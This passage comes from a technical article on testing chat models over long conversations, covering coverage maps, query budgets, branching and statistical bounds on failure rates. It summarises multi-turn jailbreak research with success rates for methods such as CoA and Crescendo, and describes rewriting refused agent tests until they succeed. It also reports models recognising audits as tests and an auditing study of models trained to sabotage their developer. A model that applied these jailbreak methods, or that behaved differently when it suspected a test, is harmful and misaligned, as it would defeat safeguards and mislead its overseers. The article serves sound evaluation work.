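| Business ethics | 63% | 63% |
| College computer science | 54% | 79% |
| Algebra | 21% | 98% |

The model changed its answers most often in the subjects where its accuracy was lowest. In algebra, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that guesses will change its answers whatever the order. The marketing result is more informative, because the model answered most questions correctly and still changed one answer in five.

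Because of daily request limits, the researchers could complete the exhaustive test in only four subjects. In business ethics, it found 70 order-sensitive questions, compared with 63 for the array of six orderings. Part of the difference may be noise, because a random change of answer had 23 chances to appear in the exhaustive test and only six in the array.

This is an early result on an old model. Options also differ from turns because the model sees all four options at once, while each turn of a conversation includes a reply that can change what follows.

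### Descriptors of a whole conversation

A tester could also keep the number of cells small by describing each conversation as a whole, for example by its length, how much its topic drifts, and the turn at which the model first fails. With four ranges for length, four for drift and five for the first failure (including "never"), the map has 80 cells, however long the conversations are.

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) measures topic drift as the number of distinct intents divided by the total number of intents. A conversation of six turns with five different intents scores 5/6, or 0.83. In that system, a language model generates the conversations by choosing among six kinds of follow-up, such as a clarification, a challenge or a change of subject.

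The drawback is that each cell merges very different histories. A customer who asks four questions about refunds and then four about delivery has a drift of 2/8, and so does one who alternates between the two subjects at every turn. If the ten message types count as intents, the 100 million eight-turn sequences divide up as follows:

| Distinct types | Drift | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 10 |
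| 2 | 0.25 | 11,430 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 695,520 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.6 million |
| 5 | 0.625 | 31.8 million |
| 6 | 0.75 | 40.2 million |
| 7 | 0.875 | 16.9 million |
| 8 | 1 | 1.8 million |

Random conversations would have five or six distinct types 72% of the time, and would use a single type throughout only once in ten million. A search has to aim for low drift, or it will almost never include a customer who keeps making the same demand.

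The point of first failure, a response descriptor, depends on the length of the conversation. A four-turn conversation without a failure goes in the "never" range, even though the model might have failed at turn five. Giving all conversations the same maximum length makes these results easier to compare.

A tester who wants to keep the order of events could record each descriptor at every turn, as the maze experiments recorded a robot's position along its path. Three descriptors over eight turns make 24 dimensions, so a map with a fixed number of cells would have very large ones. With either kind of map, the tester can run several quite different conversations that belong in the same cell and compare their scores. If the scores vary widely, the descriptors leave out something that matters, such as the number of times the model has already refused.

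## What do longer conversations reveal that single prompts miss?

An eight-turn conversation uses as many queries as eight separate messages. If each separate message has a 5% chance of drawing a wrong answer, eight of them have a 1 − 0.95^8 = 34% chance of exposing at least one. The conversation is worth running only if it has a better than 34% chance of exposing a wrong answer or reveals a failure that no single message would trigger.

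Most of the evidence comes from red teaming. Its usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a test method gets a response that the judge counts as harmful.

### Human conversations and automated prompts

In 2024, developers mostly tested their defences with programs that sent single prompts. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people hold conversations with the models instead. They tried 240 harmful requests from the public HarmBench set on four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. On three versions, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated methods combined. On the fourth, people succeeded with 70.4% of the requests, while its developers had reported 0% for automated methods.

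About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, but this does not show that the extra turns caused the success. The testers were experienced, and up to three of them could each work on a request for 30 minutes. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison and suggest an experiment in which people get only one turn.

Two other early results differ on how much the multi-turn format matters. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that the same content can get different results in one prompt than over several turns. *M2S* (2025) reports that when conversations that had made a model fail were condensed into a single prompt, they worked about as often as the originals or more often. People may have needed the conversation to discover what works, but a tester can then recheck the same failure with one query.

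### Turns or attempts?

*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that much of the apparent gain from conversations comes from having more attempts. If the judge scores every reply and one harmful reply counts as a success, a conversation of n turns amounts to n attempts. A method with an independent 10% chance of success at each turn would succeed within ten turns about 65% of the time, even if the model had no access to earlier messages.

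The scoring rule can change results greatly. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored a range of methods on 159 HarmBench requests in two ways, counting success either in the final reply only or in any of the first ten replies. The GOAT method's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 5.0% by the first rule and 66.7% by the second. The paper's own method stops once it judges that it has succeeded, so its results depend less on the rule. It averaged 82% across five models by the first rule and 89% by the second.

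Repeating whole conversations also raises the success rate. Counting only final replies, Feng and colleagues succeeded on 53.5% of the requests against GPT-5.4 with one conversation per request, and on 91.8% with up to ten. If each conversation had an independent 53.5% chance of success on every request, ten would have reached 99.9%, so some requests must be much harder than others. Against GPT-6-Astra, the model they had trained their method against, they succeeded on 38.4% with one conversation per request, while the best of eight methods without training reached 6.3%.

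*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats success in one attempt, in many attempts and in a conversation as three different quantities. It recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test starts.

Some studies compare one attempt at a single prompt with one attempt at a conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts, and that the success rate rose with the number of turns. However, it grouped its conversations by how many turns a successful one needed, while a separate program wrote the single prompts, so the comparison may favour conversations already known to work. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) also reports more harmful replies from three models in conversations than in response to single prompts with the same aim. In both studies, a conversation counts as one attempt but uses several queries.

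Longer conversations do not always have this advantage. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates on eight models. Four refused more often in conversations, and the other four refused more often in single exchanges. The comparison is rough because the two tests also used different prompts and tools.

Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, come closest to separating the effect of longer conversations from that of repeated attempts. They wrote 300 company policies with 1,100 checkable rules, such as a ban on editing students' essays, and tested six models in three ways. The first test sent a single prohibited request. The second sent two to four scripted, permitted requests before the prohibited one. The third used a program that adapted to the model's replies and held five conversations of up to seven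 turns for each rule. A rule counted as broken if the model broke it in any of the five.

| Model | Single prompt | Scripted conversation | Adaptive conversations | Ceiling for 35 single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% | 30% |
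| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% | 47% |

The last column tests the argument about attempts. Five conversations of seven turns give the program up to 35 replies per rule. If every rule were equally easy to break, 35 independent single prompts would break 1 − (1 − p)^35 of them, where p is the rate in the first column. This share is an upper bound, because differences between rules can only lower it.

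The scripted turns alone made almost no difference, except on Llama-3.1-8B, where the failure rate doubled. Extra attempts could explain the whole adaptive result for Llama-3.3-70B and nearly all of it for Llama-3.1-8B, but they cannot explain it for the other four models. On those four, the program's ability to react to replies mattered, but the experiment does not show whether it succeeded through better-written messages or through the conversation history it had built up. The exact failure rates are also uncertain because the judge was imperfect. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with people at 0.51, while people agreed with each other at 0.73.

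### Five methods on an equal budget

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares conversation methods under equal conditions. It divides each method into five components: the judge, the overall strategy, how messages are written, how failed messages are revised, and the rule for continuing, retrying or stopping. It then tests five published methods on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models.

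Conversations had at most five turns. The large budget allowed up to 50 queries per request, plus restarts after a failure if the method supported them, while the small budget allowed ten queries and no restarts. The researchers also compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows success rates against GPT-5.

| Method | 50 queries, own judge | 10 queries, own judge | 50 queries, three judges | 10 queries, three judges |
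|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

CoA drops from first place to third, and Crescendo rises from last to second. Much of the difference between the methods' published results therefore came from how many queries they used and how lenient their judges were. But all five methods use conversations, so the table can't show what ten single prompts would have achieved.

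Zhang and colleagues next swapped components between the methods, using GPT-4o as the target. How messages were written affected success most, while revision and the stopping rule had moderate effects. A combination of the best components beat both methods it came from on 19 of 21 models. Its success rate ranged from 18% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% on Ministral 3 8B.

### Strategy names as an axis

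Another experiment in the same study is directly relevant to map design. It compared two programs. One used the same strategy every time and relied on randomness to make each run different. The other used a new strategy for each run, taken from a list prepared in advance. Both had up to 15 runs and skipped requests that had already succeeded. The fixed-strategy program reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while the other program's rate rose more slowly to a comparable level. The programs also wrote their messages differently, so better writing may explain the faster start.

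Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the messages were from one run to the next, with higher scores meaning more alike. Against Llama-3-70B, the opening messages varied slightly more with the list (0.756) than with the fixed strategy (0.784), but the average over all turns was 0.784 for both. Conversations with different strategies were therefore about as similar as conversations with the same one. Similarly, when Varshney and colleagues grouped the strategies their program had planned, most were forms of role play.

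Single-prompt maps often use the style of the request as an axis. If a tester maps conversations the same way, with one row per strategy, a filled cell shows only that a conversation started with that strategy. Ten conversations that start with the same strategy may expose as many failures as ten that start with different ones. The map can therefore look complete when the conversations have explored very little, and running one conversation per cell will miss many of the failures in that cell.

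A tester can still use strategy names to vary the opening messages, but descriptors of the finished conversation, such as topic drift, are a safer choice for the map's axes.

### When nobody is attacking

Conversations can also go wrong when the user only wants help. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each of 600 instructions into small pieces of information. The instructions cover six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. In one arithmetic problem, someone makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. A simulated user first asks roughly how long it will take, then reveals at most one further fact per turn.

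They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. As a control, they put all the pieces into one prompt as a list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. Extra attempts can't explain the drop either, because a conversation ended in success as soon as the model gave a correct answer, which meant that more turns gave it more chances to succeed.

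Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs (90th percentile) with its bad runs (10th percentile) on the same instruction. In conversation, the good runs scored 16% lower, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause the problem. Models tended to guess the missing facts, answer too early and then stick with the wrong answer.

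Another test isolated the effect of the earlier turns by having the simulated user repeat every fact in one last message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list of facts with no conversation before it, so the earlier turns lowered its score by about 14 points. The shop's model could fail in the same way if a customer asks about returning shoes and mentions only later that the purchase was 45 days ago.

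Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* and found that scores fell by 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and up to 22 for the others. They then replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points, because the change helped some conversations and harmed others. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures.

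Some of those reversals may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of their strongest single-reply changes, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. The average gain is harder to attribute to chance. Neutral text of the original length worked equally well, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the failure comes from a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not from any loss of ability in the models. Under either explanation, a tester would not find the failure with a single complete prompt.

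### Drift over long conversations

A model's behaviour may also change gradually. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence, for example by flattering users or not making clear that they are AI. It used 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. Sixteen models each replied to every user message, with the original conversation up to that point as the history.

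Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks in these conversations, compared with 13.8% on single opening messages. For GPT-6-Astra, the figures were 24.0% and 19.2%. But a check counted as failed if any reply failed it. If two independent replies each had a 13.8% chance of failing, at least one would fail up to 26% of the time, so Grok's increase could come simply from checking more replies. The changes in ranking are better evidence that later turns test something different. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in conversations, mostly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more often.

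Drift can make behaviour milder rather than more extreme. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Qwen3-14B expressed its values most strongly in the first reply and more mildly later, even without instructions to favour one side. A single-prompt test would have overstated how strongly the model held them. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies a separate problem, the gradual loss or distortion of information from earlier in a conversation. It predicts that this effect levels off. If so, a conversation of moderate length would reveal most of it.

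Part of the drift may depend on what the user has just written. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a model's internal activity to measure how closely it kept to its usual role as an assistant. This depended more on the latest user message than on where the model had been one turn earlier. Requests for well-defined tasks kept the model in its role, while emotional disclosures and questions about its inner experience moved it away. A single prompt might therefore reproduce some of this drift if the tester knew what people write after hours of conversation.

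Records of real conversations can supply the messages for long test conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats in which users became deluded, and found that affectionate and intimate exchanges were associated with extremely long conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned the chats of 18 such users into 677 test histories, and found that current chatbots tested on them still showed behaviours linked to these delusions. Because the histories come from people who reported harm, they show that the failure can occur but not how often it does.

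### Telling history from repetition

Suppose the model abandoned the 30-day rule after a customer's fourth complaint. The shop's tester can rerun the conversation in four ways to find out whether the failure depends on the earlier turns.

1. Send the fourth complaint alone. If the model fails about as often as before, the failure needs only repetition.
2. Put all four complaints into one message. If the model now fails as often as it did in the conversation, what matters is the content, and a single prompt can test it.
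3. Send the whole recorded conversation again, with the model's original replies, and ask only for the last reply. This gives the failure rate to compare the others with.
4. Do the same with the model's earlier replies replaced by neutral ones. If the failure disappears, the model's own words contributed to it.

Each rerun takes one query, because the tester supplies the earlier turns as text. Running each version 29 times gives a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 10% of runs, and the whole check takes 116 queries. Holding the eight-turn conversation from scratch 29 times would take 232.

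By this standard, the clearest evidence that conversation history matters comes from conversations with no attacker, where the model receives facts one at a time and an early guess leads to a wrong final answer. If a single prompt occasionally triggers a failure, a tester can find it more efficiently by sending that prompt many times. Successful attacks include both failures that depend on history and failures that need only repetition, but for most attacks, nobody has published the reruns that would distinguish them.

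## How can a tester search long conversations on a fixed budget?

A tester has to run multi-turn conversations to find failures that depend on earlier turns. A budget of 10,000 queries allows only 1,000 conversations of ten turns.

The simplest way to use that budget is to run fixed scripts. The tester writes every message in advance and sends the same ones to every model. This makes results easy to compare, but a script stops making sense after an unexpected reply. A simulated user is a language model that plays a customer with a given goal, and it avoids this problem by responding to what the shop's model has just written. An adaptive tester also reads each reply, but chooses its next message to expose a particular failure.

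Branching, which means saving a conversation at some turn and continuing it in several ways, can reduce the work any of these requires. With a language model alone, the tester needs only the text of the earlier turns, but if an agent has issued real refunds, the tester would also have to restore the shop's records.

### Branching from shared openings

Suppose the shop's tester wants 1,000 conversations of ten turns. Running them separately takes 10,000 queries. The tester could instead run 100 openings of five turns and continue each in ten ways for five more turns, which takes 100 × 5 + 100 × 10 × 5 = 5,500 queries. This also produces 1,000 conversations, but it tests 100 openings instead of 1,000. With all 10,000 queries, the tester could branch from 181 openings and get 1,810 conversations.

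Which plan finds more failures depends on how much the opening matters. Suppose a failure is possible only after 1 in 100 openings. The table shows each plan's chance of finding it at least once.

| How often the model fails after such an opening | 1,000 separate conversations | 181 openings, ten continuations each |
|---|---|---|
| Always | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 10% of the time | 63% | 69% |
| 1% of the time | 10% | 16% |

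If the opening alone decides whether the model fails, the tester should try as many openings as possible. If failure also depends on later turns or on chance, it helps to continue each opening several times.

A similar trade-off applies when the tester wants the average failure rate. Conversations with the same opening tend to turn out alike, so each one adds less information. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two such conversations, the most precise estimate comes from this number of continuations per opening:

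continuations = √((turns in opening / turns in continuation) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

When ρ is 0.1 and the opening and continuation each have five turns, the best number of continuations per opening is three. When the opening has nine turns and the continuation has one, the best number is nine, because each extra continuation adds only one turn.

Branching is especially useful after a rare reply, such as a mistake about the returns period that occurs in 5% of first replies. To follow up the mistake in ten ways, a tester would need about 200 first replies without branching, but about 20 if they save the conversation once the mistake appears and reuse it for each follow-up.

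### Testers that learn from replies

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared testers by how much they learn from the tested model. They sort methods into three families:

- Prior knowledge only. A person or a language model writes the tests in advance, and every model gets the same ones.
- Offline interaction. The tester uses replies to messages that it did not write for the current search, such as recorded conversations. This family also includes testers that read the earlier turns of a conversation before writing the next message.
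- Online interaction. The tester sends its own messages, scores the replies and learns from what worked.

They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters for three behaviours: taking back a correct answer when the user wrongly objects, ignoring a preference the user stated earlier, and producing a specified harmful text. For the online method, they trained a small language model to write one or two user messages. The table gives success rates averaged over the five models.

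| Method | Takes back a correct answer | Ignores a preference | Produces harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing static tests | 4.4% | 25.0% | not run |
| Small model without training | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline training | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Online training, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Online training, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Online training took a few thousand queries for each behaviour. Offline training needed 10 to 100 times as much data, but it produces one tester that can look for any behaviour, so Huang and colleagues think it could become efficient for testing more than 100 behaviours. Writing more messages did not reliably help. In a separate experiment on one model, both the success rate and the efficiency fell as the number of messages rose from one to three.

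The static tests of whether a model takes back a correct answer date from February 2024. They caused Llama 3.1 and three Qwen3 models to fail in at most 1.4% of cases, while the better online method for each model caused failures in 21% to 52%. A near-perfect score on an old test set may therefore show only that a model can handle those particular messages. However, the static tests for ignored preferences still found more failures than online training did on three of the five models, though there were only 20 of these tests.

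The tester may also succeed less often on new conversations than the online success rates suggest. For the first behaviour, the researchers trained it on the same 73 openings they used to evaluate it. Some of what it learned carried over to other openings, since training on a single opening gave an average success rate of about 30% across all 73.

Repetition is the bigger problem for coverage. The trained testers tended to settle on whichever kind of message worked best. Against Qwen3-8B, every message from the one-message tester accused the model of a mix-up and demanded that it admit the mistake. Against Mistral 7B, every message stated a wrong answer. A thousand such conversations could land in one cell of a map. STELLAR's evolutionary search also found many failures but fewer kinds of them on most models in its safety test. Huang and colleagues got more variety by training several testers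 on different openings, although some of the patterns rarely worked.

### Counting sequences of tool calls

A tester can also reduce repetition by keeping track of what it has already tried. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) did this for agents by using each agent's trajectory, the sequence of tools it calls. For each agent and category of risk, a language model listed six harmful outcomes and wrote five tests for each. The 30 tests had an average of 18.3 distinct trajectories when the model wrote them independently, and 28.4 when it saw its earlier tests for the same outcome and had to write something different.

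An existing static benchmark averaged only 5.8 distinct trajectories per agent and category, but it had 429 tests, while Zhou and colleagues had 1,920. When they took random samples of 429 from their own tests, their average fell to 6.6. Most of their advantage over the benchmark therefore came from writing more tests.

Trajectories are easier to count than free text because an agent has a fixed list of tools. To count distinct complaints, someone has to decide how different two texts must be. If the shop's agent looks up an order and issues a refund, that is one trajectory, and checking the returns policy in between makes it a different one. An agent with ten tools has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible trajectories of up to three calls, so the tester can calculate what share of them the tests have reached. But a trajectory leaves out the details of each call, so a correct refund of $20 and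 a mistaken one of $2,000 count as the same.

The figure of 28.4 also describes what the language model predicted the agents would do. Among the checked conversations where an agent behaved unsafely, the agent carried out the whole predicted trajectory in 63.5%. A coverage figure should count the trajectories that agents actually followed.

After writing varied tests, Zhou and colleagues searched for failures within each one. If an agent refused a test, a second language model rewrote it up to three times while trying to keep the same outcome and trajectory. For agents based on GPT-5-mini, three independent rewrites succeeded on 34.2% of the refused tests. The rate rose to 37.8% when the rewriting model saw its earlier attempts, and to 45.6% when it also saw the agent's responses. All three methods allowed the same number of attempts, so the gain came from adapting to the agent. About 96%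 of the trajectories were still distinct afterwards, so spreading the tests out first and then searching within each one avoided much of the repetition that Huang and colleagues saw.

### Automated audits with Petri and Bloom

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, combines an adaptive tester with branching. Its current developer is Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how an audit works:

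1. Scenario. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes what to test. One example tells the tester to play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the model supports the user's irrational plans.
2. Set-up. A language model called the auditor writes the tested model's system prompt (its standing instructions), invents any tools it needs and sends the first message.
3. Conversation. The auditor reads each reply and writes the next user message or an invented result from a tool.
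4. Branching. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. It remembers the abandoned branch, but the tested model does not.
5. Scoring. A judge reads all the branches and scores the model from 1 to 10 on many dimensions, such as deception and flattery. It also scores the audit itself, for instance on how realistic the scenario was.

Each branch gives the auditor another chance to find a failure, so a bad score may reflect one failure after many acceptable replies. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to know how many branches the auditor tried on each.

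The first release had 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised that to 181. Anthropic ran each one with two auditors, giving 362 conversations per model, and three judges scored every conversation. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* gives the current version's default limit as 30 auditor turns. At that limit, 362 conversations would take up to 10,860 turns, slightly more than the shop's budget. The auditor typically uses more text than the tested model, so the query budget understates the full cost.

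Petri 2.0's published results include average scores but no coverage figure. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the "largely arbitrary" number of scenarios that could bring out each behaviour. The list of scenarios shows what the auditors tried, but to find out what is missing, a tester would first have to define the descriptors and sort the scenarios into cells.

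Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A language model reads a description of the behaviour and writes scenarios that might bring it out. It then simulates the user and any tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The published benchmarks ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and reported the share that scored at least 7.

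The tester can choose how varied the scenarios should be. At a diversity setting of 0.2, for example, 50 conversations come from ten scenarios and four variations of each. Another model then rates the diversity of the whole set, and its ratings closely followed the setting. The rating shows how much the tests differ from each other, but not which kinds of test are missing.

Gupta and colleagues also ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scores varied little for scenarios that usually brought out the behaviour or usually didn't, and varied most for those in between. A tester with a small budget could run every scenario a few times and spend the remaining queries on those with mixed results, though this would miss failures that occur in only a few percent of runs.

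Anthropic uses these methods before releasing its own models. It says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that version 3.0 includes Bloom. Anthropic also runs a larger internal audit, with 2,300 sessions per model based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page of notes on that process.

In the summaries of its 2026 system cards (reports on new models), Anthropic compares the audit results with those of earlier models. It calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit and describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. Results by topic come closer to showing where a model fails. In the multi-turn safety tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse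 on surveillance and influence operations, and a single average could have hidden both changes.

There is some evidence that audits can find serious problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated auditor examined five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

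### How realistic are simulated users?

A model may behave differently if it recognises that the user is simulated. To make this less likely, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in *Petri 2.0* with more concrete detail, and had another model check the auditor's messages and request a rewrite of any that seemed implausible. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested fell by a median of 47%. But some models also took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become too subtle for them to notice.

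The problem remains in newer models, including when their output doesn't show it. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that the model was treating an audit as a test and that this was affecting a substantive choice. Anthropic found clear signs in 43% of the conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

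Dish, an add-on to Petri, makes the setting more realistic by using the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. The shop's tester could use the shop's actual instructions and order system, with copies of customer records. This would not make the simulated customers more realistic.

Results also depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues used four user simulators to run the same scenarios on an ordinary model and on one instructed to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the simulator, the two models' average scores differed by only about one point out of ten, compared with about six for the others. A tester using only GPT-5 might have missed the behaviour. Using several simulators reduces this risk, and comparing their messages with real customers' messages can reveal kinds of conversation that none of the simulators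 produces.

### An archive of whole conversations

Petri branches from saved conversations but has no cells to fill. MAP-Elites has cells, which it usually fills with single prompts rather than conversations. *T-MAP* partly combines the two approaches by applying quality-diversity search to agents that work through many steps. However, it sorts only the prompts into cells, so the archive does not show how the interactions differed.

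An archive could instead store whole conversations. The shop's tester might sort them by topic drift and by the number of times the model refused a request, and then adapt the MAP-Elites loop as follows:

1. Pick a filled cell and copy its conversation.
2. Choose a turn at random and delete everything after it.
3. Have a simulated customer continue from there, perhaps by changing the subject or repeating a demand.
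4. Judge the new conversation, measure its drift and refusals, and put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a conversation with a lower failure score.

If every conversation has ten turns and the cut is equally likely to come after any of the first nine, each new conversation takes five queries on average. A budget of 10,000 queries would then cover about 2,000 conversations instead of 1,000.

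Saving budget this way reduces variety, because conversations in many different cells may have the same opening. The tester can limit this by reserving part of the budget for new openings, and can report how many different openings the archive contains.

Chance also affects which conversations the archive keeps. A model that usually handles a complaint well may give one terrible reply, and the archive will then keep that conversation in its cell instead of others that fail more reliably. Before reporting a failure, the tester should resend the stored conversation up to the failing turn and collect fresh replies. With 29 repeats per cell, checking 100 cells takes 2,900 queries, so the tester has to set aside nearly a third of the budget before the search begins.

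## What can be said about behaviour that was never tested?

An archive of 2,000 conversations leaves almost every possible conversation untested. The shop's tester can still estimate how often the model will fail by sampling at random from the kind of conversations customers have. The estimate's precision depends on the number of conversations in the sample, not on how many descriptors or turns they have.

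### Random samples and dimensions

Suppose the model fails in a share p of all customers' conversations. Each randomly chosen conversation then fails with probability p, however complicated it is. With n independent conversations, the typical error of the measured rate is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the tester samples 15,000 single messages and the model fails on 2% of them, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.8% and 2.2%. The standard error depends on the failure rate and the number of samples, not on the number of descriptors or turns. Longer conversations increase it only because they use more queries per sample. 15,000 queries are enough for 1,500 conversations of ten turns, which raises the standard error to 0.36 points.

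With ten descriptors, knowing the score of every message to within 0.1 could take ten billion tests. Random sampling avoids this growth in tests as descriptors are added because it estimates only the average score, which is easier than estimating the score of each message. But the tester learns little about where the failures are, and the result holds only for the distribution the sample came from. For example, a failure rate measured in June may be wrong in the week after Christmas, when many more people return gifts.

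### The rule of three

If all 15,000 messages pass, the failure rate may still be above zero. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit, the tester looks for the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 15,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/15,000, or 0.02%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain 200,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

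*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that divides the 5% between errors in both directions. This replaces the 3 with 3.7 and gives a limit of 0.025%. Both limits cover only failures the judge recognises. If the judge misses one failure in five, a limit of 0.02% becomes 0.02%/0.8 = 0.025%.

### Search results are not a random sample

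The rule of three requires tests drawn independently from the customers' distribution. An adaptive search such as MAP-Elites meets neither condition, because it builds new tests from earlier ones and favours those that draw bad replies. If it finds no failures in 15,000 tests, the tests may all be variations on a few harmless questions. Finding 300 failures would not mean that 2% of customers get wrong answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about automated red teaming, which finds severe failures but does not estimate how probable they are.

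An adaptive search can also become more likely to find a particular error as it runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) develops estimators that account for this in adaptive fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs.

Branching causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop's tester continues each of 181 openings in ten ways and sees no failures. Treating the 1,810 conversations as independent gives a limit of 0.17%. But if the opening alone decides whether the model fails, the tester has only 181 independent results, and the limit is 3/181 = 1.7%.

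A simulated customer can react to every reply without invalidating the limit, as long as each conversation starts with the same instructions and no memory of earlier ones. The limit then applies to conversations with that simulated customer. A tester who also wants to search for failures can split the query budget, for example into 12,000 queries for the search and 3,000 for randomly chosen messages. If none of the 3,000 random messages produces a failure, the limit is 0.1%.

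### Types of failure nobody has seen

Once some failures have turned up, the tester may want to know how likely the next conversation is to show a new type. The Good–Turing estimate answers this:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of conversations

Suppose the tester samples 1,000 conversations, each with at most one type of failure, and sees 40 types exactly once. The estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new type is 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because any of the 1,000 conversations could have come last, and it would then have shown a new type only if no other conversation had the same type, which is true of 40 of them.

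Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to software testing by comparing test inputs to animals caught in a forest. An input's "species" is the path it takes through the code and whether it crashes the program.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 program paths had been taken by exactly one input each, which gave an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Because a first crash would count as a new path, the chance that the next input causes a crash is estimated to be no higher than these figures.

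A related formula estimates how many types are still missing:

missing types ≈ (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

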